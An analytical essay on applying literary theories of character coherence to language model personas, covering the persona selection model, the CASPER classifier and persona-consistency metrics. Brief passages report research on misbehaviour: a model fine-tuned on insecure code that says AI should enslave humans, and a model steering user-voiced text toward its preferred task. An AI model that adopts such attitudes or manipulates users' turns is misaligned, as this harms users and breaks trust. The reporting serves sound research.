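# Literary Criteria for Character Coherence as Measures of Language Model Personas

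## Literary characters and language model personas

Literary critics have long asked what makes a character in a novel or play coherent. Researchers now ask a related question about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems converse through personas, characters with a recognisable manner and set of values, and developers want those personas to stay stable across conversations. Stability is hard to assess from behaviour alone. If a chatbot jokes with one user and is curt with another, its persona may be unstable, or the same character may be responding to different situations, much as a judge can be solemn in court and silly with her grandchildren.

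In some cases it is easy to judge whether a language model has kept the same character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how a chatbot asked to repeat a single word, such as "company", many times can eventually degenerate into producing text that resembles its training data. No character is then left to assess. At the other extreme, only the character's tone changes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its Claude models to have, says that Claude may be more playful in casual talk and more precise in technical work while its core identity stays the same. Anthropic compares this to the way people adjust their style to whoever they are speaking to. Most of the behaviour that researchers want to measure falls between these two cases, where the judgement depends on what counts as one character.

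The entry *Character* in the *Living Handbook of Narratology*, a reference work on the theory of narrative, defines a character as a text- or media-based figure in a storyworld, usually human or human-like. Critics disagree about whether such a figure is a kind of imagined person or only an arrangement of words. A persona is the character that a language model presents in conversation, and the Assistant is the default persona that developers train a chat model to present. Some papers use the term differently. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026), for example, uses "persona" to mean the written description that conditions the model. The first, wider sense suits a literary comparison better, because the character a model presents can differ from its written description.

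### How a persona comes about

Developers build a chat model in stages, and each stage shapes its personas differently. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how text continues, using a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum discussions. Much of that text is about people, and predicting it well requires some grasp of what they know and want. Marks and colleagues give the example of a short passage completed by a pre-trained Claude model. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and the fact that Linda doesn't know what David wants. Pre-training on millions of such passages leaves the model able to produce many characters, none of which is its default.

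Even at this stage, a developer can get a rough chatbot out of the model by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's next line. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question, so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation.

Post-training makes that helpfulness more reliable. Developers run the model on many such dialogues and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make accurate and thoughtful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Some of this work targets personality directly. Anthropic, for example, first added what it calls "character training" with Claude 3.

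A system prompt is text that a business or developer places before the conversation. It can tell the model to be a cheerful travel agent or a medieval knight without changing the model's parameters. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, note that such descriptions can be as detailed as the writer likes, and that a model may also have a default character. The assigned persona therefore competes with that default, the Assistant, and may slip over a long conversation, which researchers call persona drift.

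The model is the network with its parameters, and it can present many personas. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the philosophical debate over which entity in such a system, if any, could count as a mind. They report that David Chalmers argues against choosing the model because it behaves so differently across contexts that no single coherent description fits it. The same reasoning applies to literary criteria, since asking whether a network is a coherent character is a bit like asking whether a novelist's complete works are a coherent character.

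Still, the model influences every persona it presents. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters that are built identically except for their persona descriptions. Their tone and humour varied sharply, but the core of their advice stayed much the same. The persona also affected what information a character volunteered. When a user asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only the character described as an advanced physics student added that the answer differs in the floating-point arithmetic computers use.

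Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much a persona changes a model's choices in *ANIMASK*. They turned 40 stories into simulated worlds, stopped each one partway through its plot, and let language models play the characters from there. At 3,846 points where a character made a choice with consequences, they removed the persona, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories, and looked at what the model did. They rated how hard the character pushed in each action on a five-step scale, from yielding to crossing a line by force or deception. On about three choices in four, the model's action without the persona was already within the range consistent with the persona. The persona changed the outcome on fewer than one choice in five.

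A persona can look steady because its description happens to match the model's habits, and it can look out of character because the model is more cautious than the character should be. Zhang and colleagues found the second pattern in roughly one choice in six, where the model held back although the character should have pressed on. Behaviour alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether a model is maintaining a character or has been given one that already fits its habits.

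### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, published their account of how models and personas are related in February 2026. They say that the underlying ideas are not new and that their aim is to name and organise them. The persona selection model makes two claims:

1. During pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many different personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its training data.
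2. Post-training refines the model's version of one of these personas, the Assistant, and it is mainly the Assistant that users then interact with.

On this view, each post-training example is evidence about the Assistant. Training on a request and reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request.

The theory offers an explanation for why training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as asserting that AI should enslave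 humans, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the training used the same flawed code but had the user explicitly ask for it.

Marks and colleagues read this as a change of character. Somebody who secretly adds security holes to a stranger's program is more likely than average to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. The control experiment fits this reading well. Its code was identical, but the user had asked for flawed code, so writing it implied only that the Assistant was following instructions. Betley and colleagues also suggest that the assistant's perceived intent matters, though they consider the cause of the effect an open question.

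A commenter on the forum version of *The persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from people who don't know any better, so if the retrained model had stayed friendly, that could also have counted as support. One author replied that the flaws in this dataset looked egregious, unlike ordinary beginners' errors, and that the theory requires only a rise in malicious behaviour compared with the original model. This answers the point about base rates fairly well, but not the commenter's demand for surprising predictions made in advance, which would be much stronger evidence than explanations of known results.

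Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is a neutral engine, and any goals in its output belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the model has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. Some of their evidence fits neither a pure text predictor nor a character confined to its own lines, because the Assistant's preferences somehow influenced text written in the user's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the Assistant likes and one it strongly dislikes. The model continued the message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time.

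Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the work, adds that longer and more intensive post-training may make future systems less like personas. The forum essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory is already an incomplete model of AI behavior.

Even an incomplete version of the theory makes literary criteria reasonable to try. If a character largely governs what a chatbot does, and that character descends partly from characters in books, then it is closely related to what critics have studied for centuries. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) cite a finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. They also compared two versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia plus some seven thousand novels. They concluded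 that novels chiefly contribute the ability to invent plausible people. BERT fills in missing words and is far older than current chat models, so this result is suggestive at best for those models.

None of this shows that the criteria will work. The persona selection model is a theory about where behaviour comes from, and it could be entirely right even if critics' terms are too vague to score. The two sorts of character also differ in kind. Keeling and Street decline to treat the characters in chatbot conversations as a special case of fictional ones, because chatbot characters emerge from the interplay between user and model. A novelist fixes every line a character speaks, whereas a persona's lines vary each time and the user writes part of the conversation.

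Another problem is that some contradictions have nothing to do with character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised for the confusion. A critic reading that exchange in a play would look for a motive, perhaps nerves or teasing. Marks and colleagues guess that the model expected the Assistant both to say "No" to simple yes-or-no sums and to be knowledgeable, and was trying to combine these incompatible expectations. They compare the result to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. A literary criterion applied to the transcript would attribute the contradiction to the character, even though it may be an error in how the model performed the character.

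### Ines: consistency and coherence

An invented persona makes it easier to see what a proposed measure would detect. Ines is a night-shift pharmacist who is precise, dry, impatient with small talk and gentle with frightened customers. This is her whole description, as it might appear in a system prompt. Any scores given for her are also invented.

Consistency is the absence of conflict between a persona's description, statements and actions. If Ines tells one customer that she only works nights and tells the next that she has been on mornings all week, she is inconsistent, and anyone can see this by comparing the two statements. Coherence is broader and means that a persona's traits and actions make sense together, including its contradictions and changes.

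Suppose a man comes in at three in the morning, his hands shaking, with a prescription for his daughter, who has just had her first seizure. He starts talking about his dog. Ines would normally cut this short, but she asks the dog's name and keeps him talking for ten minutes while she fills the prescription. The scene conflicts with the trait "impatient with small talk", but her gentleness with frightened people explains it, and the reader learns that she can use small talk well when it does some good. E. M. Forster's distinction between flat characters, built around a single idea, and round ones, who can surprise convincingly, depends on moments like this.

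A character can also be consistent without being coherent. Ines might lecture one customer on tax law and challenge the next to an arm-wrestle. Both acts would pass a consistency check, because her description rules out neither and they don't contradict each other, but it would still be hard to say who she is.

### Tools for measurement

A probe is a fixed question that researchers put to a model at chosen points to see whether its answers have changed. One for Ines might be: "I missed a tablet this morning. Should I take two tonight?" A researcher could ask it at the start of a conversation and again after twenty and forty exchanges, and compare both the advice and the manner. Zhang and colleagues interviewed each of their characters with nine fixed questions, in two wordings, at five checkpoints. They generated each answer in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the interview could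 not influence the story. (Researchers who study the inside of a model use "probe" for something else, a small classifier that reads information from the network's internal activity. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) uses probes of that sort to show that models already encode emotion before post-training.)

An automatic judge is a language model that scores or labels another model's output. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the harm in each answer from 0 to 100, and used a similar judge to discard incoherent answers. "Coherent" here means little more than intelligible, a much weaker standard than the literary one. In *ANIMASK*, the judge compared each interview answer with the persona's description and deducted marks for violations. Such judges can score thousands of replies, too many for a human team, but their scores mean little until someone has compared them with human judgements, as Zhang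 and colleagues did with theirs.

A text embedding represents a passage as a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This gives a quick estimate of whether Ines still sounds like herself, but it can miss the most important differences. For example, "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" may get very similar embeddings.

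Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people, or judges, give the same labels to the same material. Raw agreement can flatter them, because two raters who both say "in character" nearly every time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two readers label 100 of Ines's replies. They both call 85 "in character" and 5 "out of character", and they disagree on the other ten, with each reader calling five of those "in character". Each reader uses "in character" 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The readers agree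 on 90% of the replies, but they agree on only five of the fifteen that at least one of them labeled "out of character".

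## Hochman's eight scales and their automatic scoring

Baruch Hochman's *Character in Literature* (1985) gives one of the fuller lists of what to rate in a character, with eight scales that each run between two opposites. According to the handbook entry *Character*, Hochman defended the idea of character as human-like, on moral and aesthetic grounds, against critics who treated characters as patterns of words. So his scales resemble ordinary judgements about people, such as that someone is complicated or hard to read.

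In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) turned these scales into instructions for a language model, which classified the protagonists of several thousand short stories on all eight. The table condenses their definitions, which paraphrase Hochman's.

| Scale | A character at the first pole | A character at the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Stylization / naturalism | is idealised, exaggerated or drawn to a conventional pattern | resembles ordinary people |
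| Coherence / incoherence | acts, speaks and feels in ways that form an understandable pattern | is contradictory, unpredictable or fragmented |
| Wholeness / fragmentariness | appears in enough detail to seem a complete personality | appears only in part, with large gaps |
| Literalness / symbolism | is an individual and nothing more | also stands for an idea or theme |
| Complexity / simplicity | has several traits or motives, which may conflict | has one or very few dominant traits |
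| Transparency / opacity | has thoughts and motives that the reader can see | leaves the reader unsure of them |
| Dynamism / staticism | changes noticeably over the story | stays fundamentally the same |
| Closure / openness | reaches a clear resolution | ends with important questions unsettled |

Brei and colleagues illustrate the poles with characters from *Harry Potter*. Snape is complex and Hagrid simple, Luna Lovegood is transparent and Dumbledore opaque, and Neville Longbottom changes while Voldemort doesn't. Their example of incoherence, Bellatrix Lestrange, is more debatable. They choose her because her emotions swing unexpectedly between comic and tragic kinds of madness, but a reader could equally say that these swings make her recognisable and so form a pattern.

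The definition is a problem because it puts both contradiction and unpredictability at the incoherent end of the scale. A judge that follows it closely could mark down Ines, the night-shift pharmacist, for chatting with the frightened father about his dog, simply because nobody would have predicted it.

### The figure and its presentation

In *Narrative Fiction* (1983), Shlomith Rimmon-Kenan uses only three scales, which she takes from an earlier critic, Ewen: complexity, development, and penetration into the inner life. Complexity runs from allegorical figures with names like Pride to Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov. Development runs from characters who never change to Stephen in Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. Penetration runs from Hemingway's killers, whom readers see only from outside, to Joyce's Molly Bloom, whose consciousness readers follow from within.

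These correspond fairly closely to Hochman's complexity, dynamism and transparency. Rimmon-Kenan treats them as continua, and she separates complexity from development because a character can have one without the other. Leopold Bloom in *Ulysses* is complex but doesn't develop, while the allegorical Everyman develops but is simple. Dickens's Miss Havisham is static because of a psychic trauma, and her failure to change makes her more complex.

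In his entry *Character*, Fotis Jannidis objects that both schemes confuse the figure in the storyworld with the way the text presents it. Hemingway's killers presumably have thoughts that he doesn't report, so "opaque" describes his narration at least as much as it describes the killers. Similarly, Brei and colleagues call Sirius Black fragmentary because the *Harry Potter* books never fully explain his youth or his years in prison, although he lived through all of those years in the storyworld.

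In a 1990 article, David Fishelov made one of the earliest attempts to separate the two. As *Character* describes it, he combined the opposition between presentation and storyworld with Forster's distinction between flat and round characters, so a character could be flat in presentation but round in the storyworld, or the reverse. If Ines appears in a single transcript about antibiotic doses, her presentation is flat, but she may still be a round character whose other traits would have shown with a different customer.

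Hochman's scales are hard to divide into those that describe the text and those that describe the figure. Wholeness, transparency and closure seem to describe how much the text tells, and complexity, coherence and dynamism seem to describe the figure. But Eder (2025), in *Characters in Film and Other Media*, separates four aspects of a character: the artefact (something made out of signs), the being it represents, the symbol (what it stands for) and the symptom (its causes and effects in the real world). Eder counts complexity among the qualities of the artefact, and *Characters as Artefacts*, a chapter of the same book, puts consistency there too. Hochman's literalness scale would belong under the symbol. Eder expects the four aspects to apply across media, but says that characters in interactive media, such as avatars in computer games, need further work.

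The distinction matters more in a chat than in a novel. A novel often has a narrator who can tell readers things about a character that the character would never say. In a chat, nearly everything we learn about the persona comes from its own replies, and the user's questions largely determine what those replies are about. If Ines never mentions her family, she may be a private person or nobody may have asked, and a measure that ignores this difference will partly measure the user's choice of questions.

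### How CASPER labels a character

Brei and colleagues based their system, CASPER (Character's Portrayal Classifier), on Hochman's categories, which seemed more tangible and better suited to classification by a language model than Forster's flat and round characters. They had considered Forster's terms first but rejected them because critics still disagree about what they mean, which makes them difficult to turn into instructions.

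CASPER treats each scale as a choice between its two poles, which removes the intermediate positions that Rimmon-Kenan wanted to keep. The judge labels only the protagonist, on one scale at a time. Its prompt contains the story and definitions of both poles, and for six of the scales it also includes a sample story for each pole. The judge answers A or B with a brief explanation.

To check the quality of the labels, the researchers assembled 100 stories. Fifty came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the other fifty from the same prompts. Four students at American universities, all native English speakers, labelled the protagonists after training on Hochman's definitions. Two of them read each story, and a third settled any disagreement. Their overall kappa was 0.56, which is moderate agreement.

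The researchers then compared several ways of prompting the judge. They tried putting all eight scales in one prompt, replacing definitions with lists of adjectives, and asking for a rating from 0 to 5, which they later split into two halves. They settled on one scale per prompt with definitions only, and picked the best arrangement of examples for each scale. They made these choices using the same 100 stories on which they report the judge's accuracy, so the reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

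They scored the judge by macro-F1. The F1 score for a label combines precision (the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct) with recall (the share of the true cases that it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one, and a judge can't score well by always choosing the common one. The table gives the students' agreement and the results for the main judge, Llama-70B. The last column, calculated from the published label shares, shows how many errors a judge would make by giving every protagonist the more common label.

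| Scale | Students' kappa | Students' macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1 | Judge's errors in 100 stories | Errors from always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylization | 0.64 | 88 | 68 | 30 | 28 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 69 | 63 | 5 | 3 |
| Wholeness | 0.52 | 78 | 57 | 24 | 22 |
| Literalness | 0.55 | 89 | 61 | 39 | 34 |
| Complexity | 0.61 | 84 | 62 | 19 | 13 |
| Transparency | 0.63 | 89 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
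| Dynamism | 0.84 | 87 | 84 | 13 | 27 |
| Closure | 0.56 | 93 | 75 | 22 | 41 |

On five of the eight scales, the judge made more errors than a constant rule, which gives every character the same label regardless of the story. On transparency it made the same number, and it clearly beat the rule only on dynamism and closure. This comparison is a bit harsh, since the constant rule would never identify an opaque or incoherent character, and macro-F1 rightly penalises that. But the published figures imply that the judge identified only 3 of the 15 opaque protagonists and 5 of the 22 fragmentary ones.

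The students agreed most about dynamism, perhaps because a reader can compare the beginning of a story with its end. They agreed least about coherence. The judge's rate of disagreement tended to be higher on the scales where the students' rate was higher, with a correlation of about 0.7 across the eight scales.

Brei and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini as the judge and describe the results as comparable. That is true of most scales, but on closure its macro-F1 was 39, against 75 for Llama-70B. A judge that called every character open would have scored 37. The main comparison between human and generated stories depended on closure, so the choice of judge mattered a good deal.

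### What the stories showed

For the main comparison, the researchers collected 200 human-written stories from another Reddit forum, r/shortstories, with 50 in each of four genres: domestic fiction, romance, science fiction and fantasy, and suspense. They used Llama-70B to generate a writing prompt that could have produced each story. Eight models then wrote stories from those prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote one story per prompt and the other seven wrote three each, for a total of 4,400 model-written stories.

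These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are old as of December 2026. Most are also small, and six of the seven whose size is public have fewer than 25 billion parameters. Current models may write quite different characters, so these results may not apply to them.

The majority label was the same for human-written and generated protagonists on seven of the eight scales: natural, coherent, whole, literal, complex, transparent and dynamic. On the eighth, closure, most human-written protagonists were open and most generated ones were closed. Brei and colleagues think the models "play it safe" by tying up loose ends.

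The judge's errors make some of these majorities doubtful. In the test stories, the students called 72% of protagonists stylized, while the judge called 50% stylized. The students called 34% literal, while the judge called 59% literal. Human readers might therefore have described the typical protagonist as stylized and symbolic, although the true shares could differ from those in the test stories, which came from a different forum and half of which were generated. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than the labels themselves, provided that the judge makes the same mistakes on both.

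Generated protagonists were more often stylized, dynamic and symbolic than human-written ones. Brei and colleagues suspect that the models tend to write characters whose emotions shift noticeably, for example from sadness to joy, and that such characters help to deliver a moral.

Ribó says in *Prose Fiction* that dynamic characters are far less common in short stories than in novels, because short stories have less room for change. Yet the students called 73% of the test protagonists dynamic, probably because CASPER's definition requires only noticeable development or transformation, whereas Ribó reserves the word for profound change. A character whose mood improves by the end of a story may be dynamic by CASPER's definition but hardly by Ribó's.

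Models with 14 billion parameters or more produced nearly the same distribution of characters as smaller ones, except that the smaller models wrote about 10% more stylized protagonists. Genre mattered more than model size. Protagonists in generated romances were almost all coherent, whole and transparent, while science fiction and fantasy had the most stylized and symbolic ones. Almost all suspense protagonists were also coherent and transparent, although the genre might seem to need some mystery about the main character.

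The researchers also compared the labels when a model wrote from the same prompt three times. The label stayed the same for only 3% of prompts on closure, 13.5% on literalness, 22% on coherence and 30% on stylization. Complexity had the highest share, at 53.5%. The figure for coherence seems low, because if 95% of a model's protagonists are coherent, at least 85% of its sets of three stories must be coherent throughout. But the graphs combine all seven open models, so a prompt probably counted as stable only if none of the seven changed its label.

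Even so, the exercise is worth copying for personas, which start afresh in every new conversation. A label can change between runs because the character changed or because the judge mislabelled one of the stories. Labelling the same text several times would reveal only the mistakes that the judge doesn't repeat, so separating the two causes properly requires human labels for at least some of the reruns.

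### Applying the scales to a conversation

Brei and colleagues limit CASPER to stories for two reasons. Other kinds of text may not contain enough narrative to portray a character, so scales such as wholeness would have nothing to describe. Some categories may also mean something slightly different outside creative writing. For instance, a stylized character in a report might not look like one in a story. They leave both problems to future work.

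As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied Hochman's eight scales to chatbot personas. The closest equivalents are scoring guides for role-play, in which models act out characters in an unfolding story. *AdaMARP* (2026) assesses whether a character's thoughts, actions and speech fit together causally, and whether its motives and values persist without abrupt, unmotivated shifts. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) has similar criteria and allows core values to change suddenly only after a significant plot trigger. Both also assess whether the character would still be recognisable with its name removed.

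These criteria overlap with Hochman's coherence scale and touch on dynamism. They don't show how the scales would work for an ordinary chatbot, because role-play supplies much that such a chatbot lacks, including events and, in these two systems, a written record of the character's thoughts. Each scale has to be checked separately, and Ines is a convenient test case.

**Closure** hardly applies to most chatbots, and the scale should be dropped for them. A conversation with Ines ends when the customer has his tablets or closes the window. His errand may be complete, but nothing about her has been resolved or left open. A long role-play with a plot could have closure in Hochman's sense.

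**Dynamism** can apply within a long conversation, where a later stage can be compared with the beginning, but its value is much less clear than in fiction. If Ines is curt in the first exchange and effusive by the fortieth, she is dynamic, but the change could be persona drift. The scale measures only whether a character has changed, so it doesn't distinguish drift from a change that something in the conversation gave her reason to make.

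CASPER's judge performed best on these two scales, but both depend on following a story from start to finish, and a typical chat has no such story.

On the **wholeness** scale, Ines begins as a fragmentary character, because her one-sentence description gives her no past, home or friends. If a customer asks where she trained, the model will probably invent an answer, and every such answer makes her seem more complete. But the model may invent a different answer in the next conversation, so the answers that make her seem more whole can also make her less consistent across conversations.

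A measure of wholeness should therefore count both things. The following measure is not from the literature, and its figures are invented. A researcher asks Ines the same ten questions about her life in five separate conversations. She gives a definite answer to nine of them every time, so each transcript looks 90% complete. But only three of her answers are the same in all five conversations, which suggests that most of the biography she gives in each one is not a stable part of her persona. One limitation is that the measure treats every gap as a fault, although a private person might reasonably refuse to answer half the questions.

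**Transparency** has no exact equivalent, because nobody narrates Ines's thoughts and the user sees only what she explains. When a customer asks about doubling a dose, she might answer "No, take one", or add that two tablets could make him dizzy. The second reply is more transparent, but the difference may only be length. In role-play systems that make the model write out a character's thoughts, every character becomes fairly transparent by design. In either case, a stated motive is part of the performance and may not be what produced the reply.

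**Stylization** transfers reasonably well as a description. A medieval knight who says "forsooth" in every sentence should be stylized and Ines should not, so scores need to be judged against the persona's description. The default Assistant is harder to judge because CASPER's natural pole refers to ordinary human traits, and it isn't obvious whether a character who is always patient and polite is exaggerated or just behaving as its role requires.

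**Literalness** seems the weakest candidate after closure. Hochman asks whether a character also represents an idea beyond the story, and Ines has no story. A company mascot might represent its brand, but that is weak evidence of whether the mascot is coherent. CASPER's judge also made more errors on this scale than on any other.

**Complexity** is more promising because a conversation can show a persona's conflicting traits, although which traits appear depends heavily on the situation. Twenty routine questions about antibiotics would bring out Ines's precision and dryness but never her gentleness, so a judge would reasonably call her simple. A fair test has to include a frightened customer, a chatty one and perhaps one who is both. Otherwise a low score may reflect the choice of customers, which is a practical form of Jannidis's objection.

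**Coherence** needs the least adaptation, because judging whether Ines's statements, actions and apparent motives form an understandable pattern requires neither a plot nor an ending. It is also the scale closest to what developers want to know, and its main weakness is statistical.

### When nearly every character is coherent

In CASPER's test stories, 97 of the 100 protagonists received the label "coherent" from the students. A scale can only tell characters apart if they get different scores. If a share $p$ of characters has one of two labels, the chance that two characters picked at random have different labels is

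$$D = 2p(1-p)$$

The chance that two randomly chosen protagonists get different labels on a scale is highest, at 0.5, when the labels are evenly split. In the test stories, it is 0.48 for closure, 0.39 for dynamism and 0.06 for coherence. About 94 of every 100 pairs of protagonists would therefore get the same coherence label, however different they might seem to a reader.

The few differences that remain are also hard to trust. We can calculate from the published error rates and label shares that the judge identified only one of the three incoherent protagonists and wrongly flagged three others. With the 0-to-5 rating, its macro-F1 shows that it identified none.

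Suppose a developer compares two system prompts for Ines, and she is actually incoherent in 3% of conversations under the first and 6% under the second. A judge that performs as this one did would catch a third of the incoherent conversations and wrongly flag about 3% of the others, so it would flag 4.0% of conversations under the first prompt and 4.9% under the second. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take roughly 8,000 conversations with each prompt (at the conventional 80% power and 5% significance level). Three incoherent characters are far too few to estimate a judge's error rates precisely, so the number of conversations needed could be much higher or lower, but the judge's errors would still make the difference harder to detect.

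Ratings of chat personas may well be as skewed toward coherence as the ratings of these protagonists. Brei and colleagues suggest that coherence was so common partly because they looked only at protagonists, who are usually the most developed characters in a story. A persona is always a main character in its conversation, alone or with the user. Current models also write fluently enough that outright contradictions should be rare in short exchanges.

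The obvious remedy is to ask for finer judgements. In three invented transcripts, Ines is dry and precise throughout the first, talks to the father about his dog in the second, and in the third lectures a customer on tax law and challenges the next to an arm-wrestle. A lenient judge could call all three coherent. Suppose twelve readers see the transcripts two at a time and choose the one in which Ines makes more sense as a person. All twelve prefer each of the first two to the third, and they split seven to five between the first two. These comparisons identify the third transcript as the least coherent, which the yes-or-no label missed, and they don't penalise Ines for surprising people.

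CASPER doesn't show whether an automatic judge could make such comparisons as well as readers. Its 0-to-5 rating could have preserved some of the gradations, but the researchers split the scale into two halves before checking the ratings against the students' labels, which were only yes or no.

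## How persona consistency is measured now

Researchers who test chatbot personas mostly measure consistency rather than coherence. Consistency is easier to measure because a judge only has to find a conflict. Each metric compares what the persona says with a reference, such as a line of its description or one of its earlier replies. The choice of reference largely determines which characters pass.

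### Contradiction detection

Early neural chatbots could claim to be a lawyer in one reply and a doctor in the next. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) treated such contradictions as a problem of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The two sentences are usually a reply and a statement from the persona's description.

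Researchers trained classifiers on 310,110 sentence pairs from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which people played characters from short descriptions. Annotators reduced each persona statement to its main fact, such as "I have a pet dog". Two sentences that expressed the same fact counted as entailment, and the researchers created contradictions by changing part of a fact, such as turning three sisters into four. The better of their two classifiers labeled 88% of test pairs correctly. A classifier trained on image captions labeled only 46% correctly, so training on captions did not transfer well to dialogue.

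They counted two lines as contradictory if the same persona was unlikely to say both, even if the lines did not logically conflict, such as "I don't like attending sporting events" and "I'm looking forward to going to the basketball game". This is sensible for catching errors, but it builds a theory of character into the labels. Somebody who hates sport may look forward to a game because her son is playing, and a novelist might choose that detail because it is unlikely.

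To score a reply, the classifier compares it with every statement in the description. The contradiction score is its highest confidence in any contradiction that it finds:

$$s^{\text{contradict}} = \max_{j:\,y_j = C} c_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the label for the reply paired with statement $j$, $C$ stands for contradiction, and $c_j$ is the classifier's confidence in that label. If no pair is labeled a contradiction, the score is 0. The chatbot chose its replies from a list of candidates, so Welleck and colleagues could use the score to move contradictory ones down the list. In test cases about what a character owns, the share of first choices that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. In conversations with people, the share of replies that they marked as contradictory, adjusted for differences in how strict the raters were, fell from 25% to 16%.

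*MoCoRP* (2025) describes several later methods that use these labels to improve persona consistency, along with DECODE, a dataset made for detecting contradictions in dialogue.

The method assumes that every contradiction involves only two sentences, which isn't always true. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a persona that names its spouse, later says that this person died in October 2004, and later still dates its marriage certificate to June 2018. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't, because the marriage would have taken place after the spouse's death.

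### Agreement with the prompt, earlier lines and fixed questions

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the classifier with an automatic judge, Llama-70B, and gave it three references. They wanted to improve models that simulate human users, such as a patient for a trainee therapist to practise on.

**Prompt-to-line consistency** compares each line with the persona's description. If $P$ is the description, $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the persona's lines and $J$ is the judge's verdict (1 for consistent, 0 for inconsistent), the score is the share of consistent lines:

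$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

The judge sees each line alone, without the question that it answers.

**Line-to-line consistency** compares each line with everything the persona has already said. A single conflict is enough to fail a line, which is why the formula takes the minimum:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

For this metric the judge sees the conversation so far but not the description.

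For **Q&A consistency**, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions with reference answers from the persona's description, and the model answers them at each point in the conversation. The score is the share of answers that match the reference. The description is in the model's context when it answers, so a good score may show only that it can look up the answers. *SPASM* (2026) also puts fixed questions to the model before each turn, but compares the answers by embedding distance.

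The first two metrics can disagree, as in these three invented replies by Ines to the father whose daughter has had a seizure. The scores are what a fairly literal judge might give.

| What the father does | Ines's reply | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if she is sure of the dose | "One tablet, twice a day. I've never worked anywhere but here, and I've never got that wrong." | 1 | (first line) |
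| Starts talking about his dog | "What's he called? Tell me about him while I count these." | 0 | 1 |
| Asks what to do if it happens again | "Time it. Over five minutes, call an ambulance. I saw plenty of these as a hospital pharmacist." | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.67** | **0.50** |

The metrics disagree on the two replies that both can score. Prompt-to-line consistency fails the question about the dog, the most characteristic thing Ines does, because her description says she is impatient with small talk and the judge sees only her line. The judge might have passed it if it had also seen the other side of the conversation, which shows that she is talking to a frightened man. The hospital job is her one real inconsistency, but prompt-to-line consistency misses it because her description doesn't mention her past. Only a comparison with her first reply can catch it.

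Abdulhai and colleagues found similar gaps in real data. They had three small models, Llama-8B, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, play a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient with a mental health condition. The conversations ran from 10 to 60 lines and totaled about 39,000 lines. As a chat partner, Llama-8B rarely contradicted itself but often departed from its description, scoring 0.99 on line-to-line consistency and 0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency. As a student, Gemma-2B showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.93 and 0.51.

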